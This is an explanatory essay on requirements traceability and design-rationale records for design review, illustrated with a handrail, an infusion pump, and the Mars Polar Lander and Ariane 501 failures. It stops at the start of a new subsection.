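# Requirements Traceability and Design Rationale: What a Design or Plan Must Record Before It Can Be Reviewed

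## What a reviewer cannot see in a finished design

Engineers keep records of requirements traceability and design rationale alongside a design. A traceability record links each thing a system must do to the people or documents that asked for it, the parts that do it, and the tests that show they do. A rationale record gives the reasons for a design choice, including the options the designers rejected and the assumptions they relied on. Builders and maintainers use both records, as do reviewers, who did not make the design and have to judge it largely from what its makers wrote down.

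### Who reviews, and what they can decide

In a design review, people look for errors in a design or plan before anyone builds it or carries it out. Who the reviewers are and how much power they have varies a good deal.

NASA appoints a Standing Review Board to examine a space flight project at set points, including the preliminary design, critical design and operational readiness reviews. Under NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), members come from outside the project's management chain, and the agency screens them for conflicts of interest. The board's chair may observe the project's internal reviews but may not serve on their panels. The board reports findings and recommendations but cannot order changes. A separate Decision Authority, together with a management council, decides whether the project moves to its next phase.

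In England, the Building Safety Regulator must approve the design of a "higher-risk" building (in practice mostly tall residential blocks) before construction starts. Applicants send plans of the work, documents arguing that it complies with the building regulations, and an account of how they will control later changes. Under *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023*, the regulator can approve the application, reject it or, with the applicant's written consent, approve it on conditions. For example, it can require work to stop at a named point until it has approved a missing document.

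Most of what a reviewer learns has to be in the file already, because the time for questions is short. In its *Criteria for validating, approving or rejecting building control applications*, the Building Safety Regulator counts a request for information as unanswered after one working week. If a reply lacks what the regulator asked for, it asks once more and then decides on what it has, probably by rejecting the application.

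### The parts of a handrail

A handrail is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Suppose that one runs beside a ramp outside a seaside clinic. It is stainless steel, its top stands 900 mm above the ramp, and brackets with two bolts each hold it to a concrete wall. (The example and its figures are invented and do not come from any building standard.)

A *requirement* states what a system must do, or a limit it must respect, in a way that lets someone check compliance. "The rail must take a sideways push of 1,000 newtons at any point without bending permanently" is a requirement, but "The rail must be safe" is too vague to check. A *design element* is any identifiable part of the design, such as the rail, a bracket, a drawing or a step in the fitting instructions. *Verification* means showing by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that the design meets a requirement, as a fitter does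 by pulling on the rail with a load gauge.

The *rationale* for the material is that salt air rusts ordinary steel. The designer considered painted steel but rejected it because the clinic could not afford regular repainting. An *interface* is a boundary where two parts meet and something passes between them. Here the load on the rail passes through the bolts into the wall, so the rail's designer depends on whoever builds the wall to put sound concrete behind every bracket.

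A reviewer standing on the finished ramp can measure the height, identify the metal and tug at the rail. That leaves a lot out.

| What the reviewer cannot tell from the rail | In this case | Record that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Which need a part serves | Whether 900 mm suits patients with walking frames or merely lines up with a window sill | A requirement with a trace link (a recorded connection) to whoever asked for it |
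| Which options the designers rejected | Why they did not use painted steel | A decision record: a short document that states one choice and its rationale |
| When the choice stops being right | Nobody may clean the ramp with bleach, which attacks stainless steel | The assumptions listed in the rationale |
| What the makers of neighbouring parts agreed to supply | 120 mm of solid concrete behind each bracket | An interface control document: an agreed, change-controlled description of what passes between two parts |

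Assumptions are probably the easiest of these to lose. If the clinic's cleaners switch to bleach, a good choice of metal for the rail becomes a bad one, even though the rail hasn't been altered and will look fine for some time. The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) tells applicants for high-rise approval that their plans must not rely on unreasonable assumptions about the occupied building, including its maintenance and how its residents behave. A reviewer can check this only if the designers have written their assumptions down.

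Trace links can also form a chain, called a trace path, from a need through a requirement and a design element to a test. Engineers can measure how much of a design the links cover. But a poor starting point limits how useful a trace path can be, and practitioners have had the most trouble with the start.

### Where requirements come from

The standard definition of traceability, from Gotel and Finkelstein's *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), is "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins to the system's use and later revision.

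They divided a requirement's life at the requirements specification, the document that lists what everyone has agreed the system must do. Pre-specification traceability covers what happened to a requirement before it entered the document, including who wanted it, what they said and how it changed in discussion. Post-specification traceability covers what became of it afterwards in designs, code and tests. An engineer may need to trace in either direction on either side of the document, for instance from a patient's complaint forward to the figure of 900 mm, or from the figure back to the patient, so the division is not quite the same as one between backward and forward tracing.

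Tracing poses different problems before and after the specification, as Finkelstein (1991) had already pointed out in *Tracing Back from Requirements*. After the specification, a single statement, such as a time limit, is spread across the code, and the engineer has to trace the pieces back to it. Before the specification, statements from many people merge into one, and the engineer has to separate them. The 900 mm might combine a physiotherapist's advice, a clause in a standard and an architect's liking for the line of the window sill. Anyone who wants to raise the rail needs to know which of these can be relaxed, and the number alone doesn't show this. Finkelstein observed that in practice tracing tends to stop at the customer's signature on the specification, which leaves out the harder task of separating the merged statements.

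Gotel and Finkelstein gathered their evidence over a year from more than 100 practitioners with between nine months and 30 years of experience. They ran five focus groups with 37 people at different sites of one British company. They sent out 80 short questionnaires and got 69% back, then sent 39 longer ones, tailored to each person's job, and got 85% back. They interviewed respondents, sat in on requirements workshops, and reviewed over 100 commercial tools and research products.

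They concluded that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability arose from missing or inadequate tracing before the specification, while existing tools mainly supported tracing after it. Practitioners complained most often that they could not find or reach the people a requirement came from and the people who had worked on it. When the documents did not answer their questions, engineers looked for someone to ask. Some blamed office politics for keeping the sources out of reach. Others had lost track of who had been involved, which happened more in projects split among several teams and less in small ones, where everybody knew who was responsible for what.

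Gotel and Finkelstein also explained why the gap persists. The people who can record where a requirement came from often will not need that information later themselves. They see the task as optional, get little time for it, and cannot predict which details a later reader will want.

Gotel and Finkelstein's study relies on what practitioners reported. It gives no count of problems by type, so "most" cannot be quantified, and it did not measure how many faults better records would have prevented. It is also more than 30 years old. Later work points the same way, though much of it supports the claim that tracing requirements to their origins is neglected, not that the neglect does harm. Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues, in *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (2022), reviewed 67 articles and interviewed ten practitioners. They identified 13 uses for such tracing, including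 finding out why a requirement exists and who can answer questions about it. They also found that people often expect the effort of recording origins to outweigh the benefit. *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024), which covers 77 articles from 1992 to 2022, still describes this side of traceability as much less researched.

A reviewer can find every requirement in a file linked to a part and a test and still not know whether anyone needed what the requirements specify. Before NASA will hold a Mission Concept Review, an early review of a proposed mission, the team must have clearly identified the need for the mission.

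### Making the record orderly

Designers who write everything down still have to choose between describing what happened and giving a tidier account. Parnas and Clements argued for the tidier account in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986).

Parnas and Clements argue in "A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It" that no software system has ever been designed by moving rationally, in order, from requirements to code, and that probably none ever will be. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Facts turn up late and force designers to backtrack, and since nobody likes to throw work away, the result differs from what a fresh start would have produced. There is more detail than a person can hold in mind, outside circumstances change, and people make mistakes. Designers also have favourite ideas they want to try, or are under pressure to save money by reusing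 something from another project.

They advised designers to follow the ideal process as closely as possible and to produce the documents it would have produced: a statement of requirements, a division of the system into modules, a specification of each module's interface, the internal design of each module, and finally the code. Where a fact is missing, the designers note the gap where the fact belongs and carry on, expecting that part to change. When they find an error, they correct it and every later document it affects. When the system changes years afterwards, they rewrite the documents as if the change had been in the design from the start.

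Parnas and Clements compared this with mathematics. A mathematician's first proof is often complicated, and the published one is a simpler proof found later, because readers care whether the theorem is true, not how someone discovered it.

Parnas and Clements wanted the documents to be the medium of design, written throughout the project rather than at the end, so that no decision counted as made until it was in them. They were scathing about documentation written in the last weeks of a project, when its writers know the system so well that they no longer think the big decisions are worth explaining and instead note down small details they are afraid of forgetting. They departed from the ideal record in one respect, by keeping every alternative they had considered and rejected, with their reasons for doing each.

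Their one piece of evidence that the effort is worthwhile was a 1978 requirements document for the A-7E aircraft's software, which Parnas co-wrote. Years later, testers still used it to choose their tests, and engineers used it to describe what a change could and could not affect. This is decent evidence that a careful document stays useful, but it does not show that reviewers find more errors with one.

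The comparison with proofs also holds for only some design reasons. A reader can check a published proof line by line without knowing how its author found it, and can likewise look up whether stainless steel withstands salt air. But other reasons are claims about the past. Suppose the clinic's rail has two-bolt brackets because a crate of them was left over from an indoor job. The tidy record would include a load calculation, perhaps a correct one, but leave out the crate. A reviewer who knew about the crate would ask whether the brackets will rust.

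A reason written after a choice may report what decided the choice, or only what can be said in its favour. The same problem arises, in a harder form, when an AI system gives reasons for its own output. *Rational design process*, a University of Washington lecture slide, calls the tidied account "revisionist history" and adds that designers who cannot produce one have an unclear design. That seems right, so trying to write one has some value as a check. A successful attempt doesn't show that the stated reasons decided the choice, though, because a fluent designer can write an orderly account of a choice made for other reasons.

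### Reviewable and correct

Reviewability is the degree to which a competent outsider can find a design's errors from its record, with the time and access available. A design is correct if it does what it has to do. A design can easily have one of these qualities without the other. A handrail with no paperwork may be strong, and another may have a file so clear that a reviewer sees within ten minutes that the bolts are too short.

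Under English building law, the regulator may refuse an application because the design would break the building regulations, or because the application is "not sufficiently detailed" to determine whether it would. A refusal on the second ground does not mean the regulator has found anything wrong with the building. This ground is necessary because a reviewer cannot tell a sound design from a dangerous one without enough detail.

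Lack of detail is also the more common ground for rejection. In *Getting building control applications right*, the Building Safety Regulator analysed a selection of the applications it had rejected. Among those for work on existing buildings, 89% lacked sufficient detail and 50% described work that would contravene the regulations. For new buildings the figures were 73% and 45%. The categories overlap, but at least 39% of the rejected applications for existing buildings (89% minus 50%) and 28% of those for new ones (73% minus 45%) lacked detail without the regulator having found a breach. It is impossible to tell from these figures how many of those designs were sound. The regulator also gave no counts, and the new-build percentages would fit a sample of only eleven applications, so they deserve little weight beyond the general pattern.

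Submitting more documents does not solve the problem. According to the regulator, applicants under the previous system often cited a part of the building regulations and attached hundreds of pages of plans without explaining them. It now wants applicants to identify what has to comply, say which standards they applied and why those suit the project, and explain how the evidence shows compliance. For cladding, an earlier applicant might have written "compliant with Part A" (the part on structure). The regulator now wants an explanation of how the panels are fixed, what load they impose and how the building carries it. It may approve a design with minor details outstanding if the design shows substantive compliance and the missing details do not compromise life safety, but it will not normally wait for evidence that compliance depends on, such as a test certificate.

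The regulator suggests judging whether an application has enough detail by giving it to a colleague who has not worked on the project and seeing whether they can follow the reasoning. This test is sensible and easy to run, but it sets a lower standard than the definition of reviewability, because a colleague can follow the whole argument without noticing that the bolts are too short.

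## Tracing requirements to design elements and tests

A reviewer who can follow a file's argument still needs trace links, which connect each requirement to the part that meets it and the test that checks it, and each part to whatever made it necessary. For example, a hypothetical infusion pump pushes a drug from a syringe into a patient's vein at a rate the nurse chooses, and one requirement is that the delivered rate stay within 5% of the chosen rate. A reviewer should be able to trace that requirement to the motor controller, then to a bench test and its result, without asking anyone.

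### Setting up the links

The team first chooses which types of item to link and which links to require, a plan engineers call a traceability information model. For the pump, it might choose hazards, needs, requirements, design elements and tests. It might then rule that every requirement must link to a need or a hazard, to at least one design element, and to at least one test. Without such a rule, nobody can tell a missing link from one the team never meant to make.

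Next, every item gets a permanent identifier, such as "REQ-014". A section number such as "3.2.1" is unsuitable because it can change when someone inserts a paragraph. If the team deletes REQ-014, it should retire the number, because reusing it would make old test reports appear to cover the new requirement. Recording the item's version with each link also helps later readers know which wording the engineer linked to.

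Each requirement should make one checkable statement. The requirement "If air enters the line, the pump must stop and sound an alarm within two seconds" makes two, so an engineer could in good faith link it to the buzzer but not the motor, and it would still show up as linked. Design elements also need the right level of detail. A link to "the software" is too vague to be useful, and linking to every line of code would take far too much work. A reasonable choice is the smallest unit that somebody could change or test on its own.

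The team then records links as the work proceeds. The engineer who writes the motor controller links it to the accuracy requirement on the day the controller goes into the design, while the connection is easy to remember. Teams can also reconstruct links afterwards, partly with software, but these links are guesses that somebody has to check.

A change to a requirement, design element or test can make its links wrong, so the team marks each of those links as suspect until someone has reread the items at both ends. Suppose doctors ask for 3% accuracy instead of 5%. The links from that requirement to the motor controller and to the bench test become suspect. The earlier test result shows only that the device met the old 5% limit. If the engineers then alter the motor controller, its links to other requirements become suspect too.

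Finally, someone audits the links in both directions. An auditor can trace forwards from the requirements to find things the pump should do that nobody has designed or tested, and backwards from the design elements to find things it does that nobody asked for. Both searches take minutes with a tool. Checking whether the links are valid takes longer, because a person has to open a sample of them and read what is at each end.

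### Requirements that the design creates

A derived requirement arises from a design choice rather than from a higher-level requirement. For example, if the pump's designers choose a lithium battery, they need a circuit that stops it overcharging. No nurse asked for that circuit, and the need for it would disappear if the designers chose a different battery.

Derived requirements are awkward to trace because they break the rule that everything should link upwards. Inventing a link to a higher-level requirement, such as "the pump must be portable", completes the table but makes the record misleading. Leaving the link blank makes the requirement look like a mistake. It is better to mark the requirement as derived, link it to the design choice that produced it, and record the reason.

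DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, obliges developers to pass derived requirements to the people doing the system's safety assessment. The assessors need this information because they may have finished their first analysis before the developers made the design choice behind a requirement. For example, a charging circuit that cuts the power to protect an infusion pump's battery might also stop an infusion, and the team that designed the circuit might not notice.

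A busy engineer can label any orphan "derived" to avoid explaining it. A reviewer can guard against this by asking which design choice led to each orphan labeled this way.

### What the rules demand

Regulators and standards bodies in several industries require tracing but differ on which links developers must keep. The table compares DO-178C, the car industry's functional safety standard ISO 26262, NASA's software rules (NPR 7150.2) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) quality rules for medical devices.

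| Rules | Version | Links that developers must keep |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | 2011; the US aviation regulator accepts it through Advisory Circular 20-115D (2017) | System requirements to high-level software requirements, then to low-level requirements, then to source code; requirements to test cases, then to test procedures, then to results |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Each safety requirement to its source one level up, to the lower-level requirement or design that carries it out, and to the plan for verifying it |
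| NPR 7150.2 | Revision D, 2022 | Higher-level requirements to software requirements; software requirements to hazards, design components, verification and recorded faults; design components to code |
| FDA device rules (21 CFR Part 820) | Revised rule, in force since 2 February 2026 | Design outputs (such as drawings and code) to design inputs (the requirements), by a method that the manufacturer documents |

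How much tracing is required depends mostly on how much harm a fault could do. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Developers at level D need not trace down to source code. NASA also requires fewer links for its less critical classes of software. ISO 26262 covers only safety requirements, so it doesn't require car makers to trace any others.

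The FDA's rule is the newest and the least specific. Before February 2026, the FDA's own text on design controls required manufacturers to document design outputs well enough for someone to judge whether they met the inputs. The revised rule adopts an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, which explicitly calls for methods of tracing outputs to inputs. Under the revised rule, manufacturers choose which types of items to trace and in how much detail.

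An engineer could satisfy a careless auditor on most of these points with a table full of ticks. DO-178C, as written, requires more. Reviewers must compare the content at both ends of the link to check that developers have carried the system's requirements into the software requirements.

### Counting coverage on the pump

Suppose the pump has 20 requirements and 25 design elements. In an audit, the team finds that 18 requirements link to a design element, 16 link to a passed test, and 15 link to both. The team also finds that 22 design elements link back to a requirement. Coverage is the number of items with a given type of link divided by the number that should have it.

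| What the team counts | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements with a link to a design element | 18 ÷ 20 | 90% |
| Requirements with a link to a passed test | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Requirements with both links | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% |
| Design elements with a link back to a requirement | 22 ÷ 25 | 88% |

The team has to count the 75% separately because it does not follow from the 90% and the 80%. At most 16 requirements can have both links, since only 16 have a passed test. At least 14 must have both, since 18 and 16 add up to 34, which is 14 more than the 20 requirements. If a manufacturer reports only the first two figures, the reviewer can tell only that the third is between 70% and 80%.

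Knowing that the figure is 15 also lets the reviewer sort out the other five requirements. Three of them (18 − 15) link to a design element but not to a passed test. The test may not have been written or run, or the pump may have failed it, and the reviewer needs to know which. One requirement (16 − 15) has a passed test but no design element. Something in the pump must have produced the pass, so most likely someone forgot a link, but the test may also be so weak that almost anything would pass it. The last requirement has neither link, and perhaps nobody has started on it.

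That leaves the three design elements with no requirement behind them. Suppose that they are a routine that speeds up the number entry when a nurse holds down a key, a service socket on the circuit board, and a block of code that came with the motor controller from an older pump. The reviewer will want to know why each is there and what it could do to the dose:

- The fast-entry routine may meet a real need that nobody wrote down. If so, the team should write the requirement and test it, including whether a nurse can overshoot and set ten times the intended rate.
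- The service socket may come from a design choice, which would make it a derived requirement. The reviewer then asks whether the safety analysts have seen it, and what happens if someone plugs something in during an infusion.
- The old code may do nothing. In that case the reviewer asks why it is still there, and how the team knows that no setting or fault can switch it on.

Software teams can also look for unexplained elements by running tests. Under DO-178C, at all but the lowest software levels, developers run tests based on the requirements and measure which code the tests never exercised. They then have to explain why that code was not exercised. A test or a requirement may be missing, the code may serve no purpose, or it may have been deliberately switched off in this version of the product.

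Coverage is useful for finding these gaps, but it is a poor measure of safety. It gives every requirement the same weight, so the figure is the same whether the one requirement with no links concerns the colour of the casing or the air alarm. It also depends on how finely the team divides the requirements, so a team can raise its score by merging an unlinked requirement with a linked one, without any further design work or testing.

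### What real submissions look like

Mäder, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, examined the tracing in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the FDA. They found nine widespread problems, which made it harder for regulators to judge in reasonable time whether a product was safe. Some of the researchers worked at the FDA, so they described the difficulty from the reviewer's side. Disorderly files, like incomplete ones, hinder reviewers with limited time, as the English building regulator also found with high-rise applications.

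Ten submissions is a small sample, and judging them required expert reading. In *Mind the Gap*, Rempel, Mäder and colleagues (2014) tried to make the comparison more systematic. They turned the text of a safety guideline into a formal model, essentially a diagram with a node for each type of item and a line for each link that the guideline prescribes. They compared this diagram with the links a project had recorded and found missing trace paths, redundant links and inconsistent data.

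The pump shows why the diagram is worth drawing. Suppose the applicable guideline calls for a path from each hazard to a requirement and from there to a test, but the team has linked its hazards directly to tests. The team's table would have no gaps, because every hazard has a test beside it. Comparing the team's links with the guideline would show that the requirements are missing from the path, so nobody can look up what the pump is supposed to do about a hazard or judge whether the test is the right one.

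Rempel and colleagues applied the method to seven safety-critical software projects, and none fully conformed to its guideline, even though the organisations knew they had to trace. However, a single missing link would be enough to rule out full conformance. The study also measured conformance, not safety, so the result does not show that any of the seven systems was dangerous. A missing link may mean that somebody skipped a test, or that they ran it and forgot to record it.

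### How Mars Polar Lander lost a sentence

NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, and its controllers never heard from it again. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the most probable cause of the loss is that the software shut down the descent engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the ground. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

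Nobody can prove this explanation, because the project had decided, to save money, that the lander would not transmit data during its descent. The board that wrote the report called the evidence for it compelling but still considered six other failure modes plausible, including rough ground and loss of control.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. But the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the jolt could make a sensor give a brief false signal. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would therefore always count as a touchdown, and one shorter than 10 milliseconds never would. In tests,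 the average false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.

The system requirements had three numbered items on touchdown sensing. The first included a safeguard that use of the sensor data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height the project later raised to 40 metres. The next step was to carry these items into the software requirements specification. The board's report compares the two documents side by side, and the table below breaks that comparison into single statements.

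| Statement in the system requirements | In the software specification? |
|---|---|
| 1. Read the sensors 100 times a second | Yes |
| 1. Start before entry, to keep the load on the processor steady | Yes, in substance |
| 1. Do not use the data until 12 m (later 40 m) above the surface | **No** |
| 2. Test each sensor before using its data | Yes |
| 2. Base that test on two readings in a row | Yes |
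| 2. Ignore a sensor that appears to have failed | Yes |
| 3. Decide on touchdown from two readings in a row by one sensor | Yes |

All three numbered system requirements have a counterpart in the software specification, so coverage is 100% when counted by item, but only six of their seven statements do, so coverage is 86% when counted by statement. A link from item 1 to the software specification would have been valid even though the specification omitted the part of item 1 that protected the lander.

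Accounts differ on whether the software team had a requirement to ignore the false signals. JPL's report states in one passage that it did. Leveson, who compared five spacecraft losses, including this one, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, wrote that the software requirements did not specifically describe the signals. The side-by-side comparison of the system and software requirements largely settles the matter. A system-level requirement was meant to cover brief false signals, among other sensor faults, but did not mention those signals, and the software specification had no such requirement.

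The programmers' code was reasonable, given the document they had. When a sensor gave two positive readings in a row, the software set a marker to "touchdown". At 40 metres it checked whether any sensor was reporting contact, so that it could ignore one that had jammed. The jolt from the legs had happened about a minute earlier, so every sensor passed as healthy. But nothing had reset the marker, so the software, which was now permitted to act on a touchdown, would have cut the engines. For the next lander, due to fly in 2001, engineers fixed the fault with one line of code that cleared the marker before each check.

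#### Why the inspections missed it

Lockheed Martin's engineers held walkthroughs of the requirements, the design, the code and the test plan, in that order. According to JPL, these were well attended, and someone recorded the actions and later closed them. But the missing sentence was hard for inspectors to notice, because the code appears to satisfy all four of the specification's statements on touchdown sensing. An inspector would have found the discrepancy only by comparing the specification with the document it came from.

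An inspector who knew about the false signals might have found the fault anyway. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown signs of them, and the code walkthrough took place on 30 June. But the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend, and nobody present knew how the sensors behaved. The board also thought that flow diagrams would have helped, since this kind of error is hard to spot by reading code.

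The tests had the same omission, because engineers wrote them to check the stated requirements. They did test a sensor that was stuck on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave them some confidence. In June 1998 they unfolded the legs with the touchdown code running, but an error in a wiring drawing kept the sensors from registering. After correcting the wiring, they pushed up on the footpads to check that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again. Spaceflight Now quoted Thomas Young, who led a separate review for NASA, as saying that the underlying cause was inadequate software design and system testing. That is also a fair reading, since repeating the leg test might well have exposed the fault even though the specification was incomplete.

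JPL had one more chance to catch the problem after NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, when it asked more than 50 senior experts to look for ways in which the lander could fail. They identified a premature touchdown signal as one of them, but had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described in general terms how it had designed and tested the software. If they had asked to see the software requirement that implemented the 40-metre rule, they would have found that there wasn't one.

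The fault was discovered by accident during a test of the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, released it when he noticed the mistake, and was surprised when the thrust stopped.

Tracing each statement would probably have exposed the missing sentence years before launch, but it is less certain that anyone would have seen why it mattered. The sentence gave a height without a reason, and a busy engineer might have judged that the check for failed sensors already covered it. Leveson makes this point about the rationale and argues that complex systems need both requirements tracing and a record of the reasons for the design.

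JPL also describes a fault in the same lander that better links would not have caught. The software was supposed to switch to a backup receiver if no command arrived for a set time. The requirements closely resembled those for other missions, and the walkthroughs were again well attended. After landing, however, the software would not start the countdown until it had received a command, so if the receiver had failed during descent, the switch would never have happened. The tests had apparently covered only the logic used before landing. A trace table could have correctly linked the requirement to its code and a passed test, even though the function would not have worked when the lander needed it. The board did not think that this fault caused the loss.

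### The case against tracing

The most common complaint about tracing is how long it takes. Even the small pump has 500 possible pairs of requirement and design element (20 × 25), and somebody has to decide which are real. Upkeep may take longer than the first pass. If each requirement in a larger product links to four design elements and three tests, and the team edits 300 requirements in a year, that makes 2,100 suspect links to recheck. At five minutes each, this takes 175 hours, or more than four working weeks for one engineer, and five minutes is optimistic if the engineer reads both ends of each link.

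People under pressure will clear the flags without reading. The resulting stale link is arguably worse than a missing one, because a reviewer who sees a gap is prompted to ask about it but has less reason to question a link that looks valid.

Links can also turn into paperwork that engineers produce for auditors and nobody uses. Leveson describes how quality assurance often becomes only a check that the right documents exist. Her clearest example is a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in April 1999, after an engineer entered a wrong constant in the flight software. The quality assurance staff checked that the report listing the constants had all the proper signatures. They left checking the constants to the engineers, and nobody tested the values used in flight. A trace audit that only counts links likewise doesn't check whether the linked content is correct.

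Defenders of tracing can accept most of this criticism and reply that it applies only to tracing everything equally. In *A Case Study on Value-Based Requirements Tracing*, Heindl and Biffl (2005) had a project vary the precision of its tracing according to each requirement's value, risk and likelihood of change. This took about 35% of the effort that full tracing would have taken. However, this single case study did not measure the faults that engineers might have missed by tracing less.

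For a safety-critical product, it makes sense to start with a safety claim. The pump's manufacturer might claim that the pump never delivers more than a millilitre after a nurse presses stop. The team would then trace every requirement, design element and test that the claim depends on, statement by statement, and have someone read both ends of each link. The requirement for the casing's colour can be left untraced. Under this approach, whether 75% coverage is acceptable depends on which five requirements are untraced.

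A study by Lutz, cited by Leveson, suggests where the extra care should go. It examined 387 software errors found in testing two other spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that affected safety arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the system needed, or because engineers had misunderstood how the software connected with the rest of the system. Links from requirements up to needs and hazards, and across to neighbouring parts, are more likely to help with these problems than links from requirements to code, which would do little about either.

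Selective tracing is difficult because somebody has to know in advance what a safety claim depends on. Anyone choosing what to trace for Mars Polar Lander would have included touchdown sensing, but probably not the requirement to keep the processor load steady, which looks like housekeeping. Yet engineers had added that requirement after trouble on earlier missions, and it is why the software was already reading the sensors when the legs unfolded.

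## Recording why a design choice was made

A trace link can lead a reviewer from the infusion pump's overcharge circuit to the designers' choice of a lithium battery, but it won't explain why they chose it. The explanation belongs in a decision record. Each choice should have its own record because a team may later reverse one choice and keep the others.

### What a usable record contains

The table shows a record for the battery. The entries, like the pump, are invented.

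| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Which type of battery should run the pump away from the mains? |
| Options | Lithium-ion, nickel-metal hydride, lead-acid |
| Criteria | Runs the pump for 8 hours; weighs 300 g or less |
| Choice | Lithium-ion, at about 200 g. Nickel-metal hydride would weigh about 500 g and lead-acid more than 1 kg |
| Assumptions, with limits | The pump draws 5 watts or less; the room stays between 5 and 40 °C |
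| Evidence | Report of a test that discharged three battery packs at 5 watts |
| Owner | Lead electrical engineer |
| Events that reopen the choice | A new motor; a plan to use the pump outdoors |

The limits make the assumptions checkable. Running the pump for 8 hours at 5 watts takes 40 watt-hours, so the designers chose a 40 watt-hour battery. If a new motor raises the draw to 6 watts, the battery will last only 6 hours 40 minutes and the pump will miss its target. An engineer who reads "5 watts or less" can work this out quickly. If the record had only "the battery is large enough", the engineer would have no limit to compare the new motor with.

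Listing the criteria separately from the options helps reviewers see whether they disagree with the designers about an option or about a criterion. If they doubt that a nickel pack weighs 500 g, they can ask someone to weigh one, but if they think nurses would accept a heavier pump, they have to take that up with the hospital. The record of rejected options is also useful if the criteria change. For example, the nickel battery is worth reconsidering if the weight limit rises to 600 g.

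The record includes an owner because documents never answer everything, and the right person to ask can be hard to find. A job title stays accurate longer than a person's name. The record also lists the events that should reopen the decision, because few people reread old decisions without a prompt. A team can create that prompt by linking the record to the motor, so that a change of motor marks the link as suspect.

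### Four forms of record

Horst Rittel and Werner Kunz devised the issue-based information system (IBIS) in 1970. Its users write down each issue as a question, then the possible answers, then the arguments for and against each answer. The resulting network keeps the rejected answers alongside the selected ones. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) explains that Rittel saw design problems as open-ended and controversial. He thought no objective test could show when designers had finished defining a problem or settled a disagreement, so they had to use judgement and politics.

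Suppose the pump's designers are discussing whether it should restart by itself after a power cut. One says yes, because otherwise the patient misses a dose. Another says no, because a nurse may have changed the syringe in the meantime. That objection raises a new issue, whether the pump can detect a changed syringe. IBIS suits this stage, when people are still working out what the problem is. It's less convenient for a reviewer who has to read a long debate a year later to find one fact.

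The questions, options and criteria method (QOC), which MacLean and colleagues described in 1991, is better for comparing options designers already know about. The designers draw a line from each option to each criterion and mark it positive if the option does well on that criterion and negative if it does badly. Sutcliffe and Ryan, in *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (1997), taught it with the example of shelves for a house. The options included open and glass-fronted shelves, and the criteria included easy access and safety from climbing children. Open shelves would presumably get a positive line for access and a negative one for safety.

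The lines don't show how much each criterion matters, so the diagram alone cannot settle the choice. Sutcliffe and Ryan thought the notation also seemed to inhibit detailed reasoning. When they had about a dozen software designers use QOC on a safety device for a gas jet, the group stayed with broad options such as "hardware" and "software".

Michael Nygard proposed architecture decision records for software teams in 2011. Each record is a page or two of plain text, stored with the code, that gives the context, decision, status and consequences. When a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. This suits long-running projects whose members change. Nygard's format has no separate headings for evidence or for events that would reopen the decision, so a team working on something dangerous should add them. For the early stages of design, *Capturing Design Decision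 Rationale with Decision Cards* presents cards as an even easier way to note choices and reports trying them with novice and expert designers.

NASA's practice is to attach a rationale to each requirement, including the reason for it and any assumptions behind it. This works well for limits that other teams must obey but did not help choose. Mars Polar Lander's height limit might not have been lost in copying if it had been followed by "because the legs can trigger the sensors as they unfold". But this rationale only explains why a requirement exists, so the designers still need a decision record to explain how they chose to meet it.

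### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. Less than 40 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software in a unit practically the same as one on Ariane 4.

The unit was the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's attitude and movement. Ariane 5 carried two, with identical hardware and software. The main computer steered using data from one and would switch to the other if the first failed.

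Part of each unit's software aligned its sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds, they could restart it without a fresh alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. This requirement was more than ten years old, and controllers had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same. The board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

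The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, some ten seconds before the alignment function was due to stop, the value became too large to convert. The backup unit's computer shut down, and the active unit's computer did the same about 0.05 seconds later.

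The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The units shut down because the specification required a unit's processor to stop after any error of this type. The engineers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to switch off the faulty unit and use the healthy one. That doesn't work for a design error in the software, because both units have it.

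#### Three variables without protection

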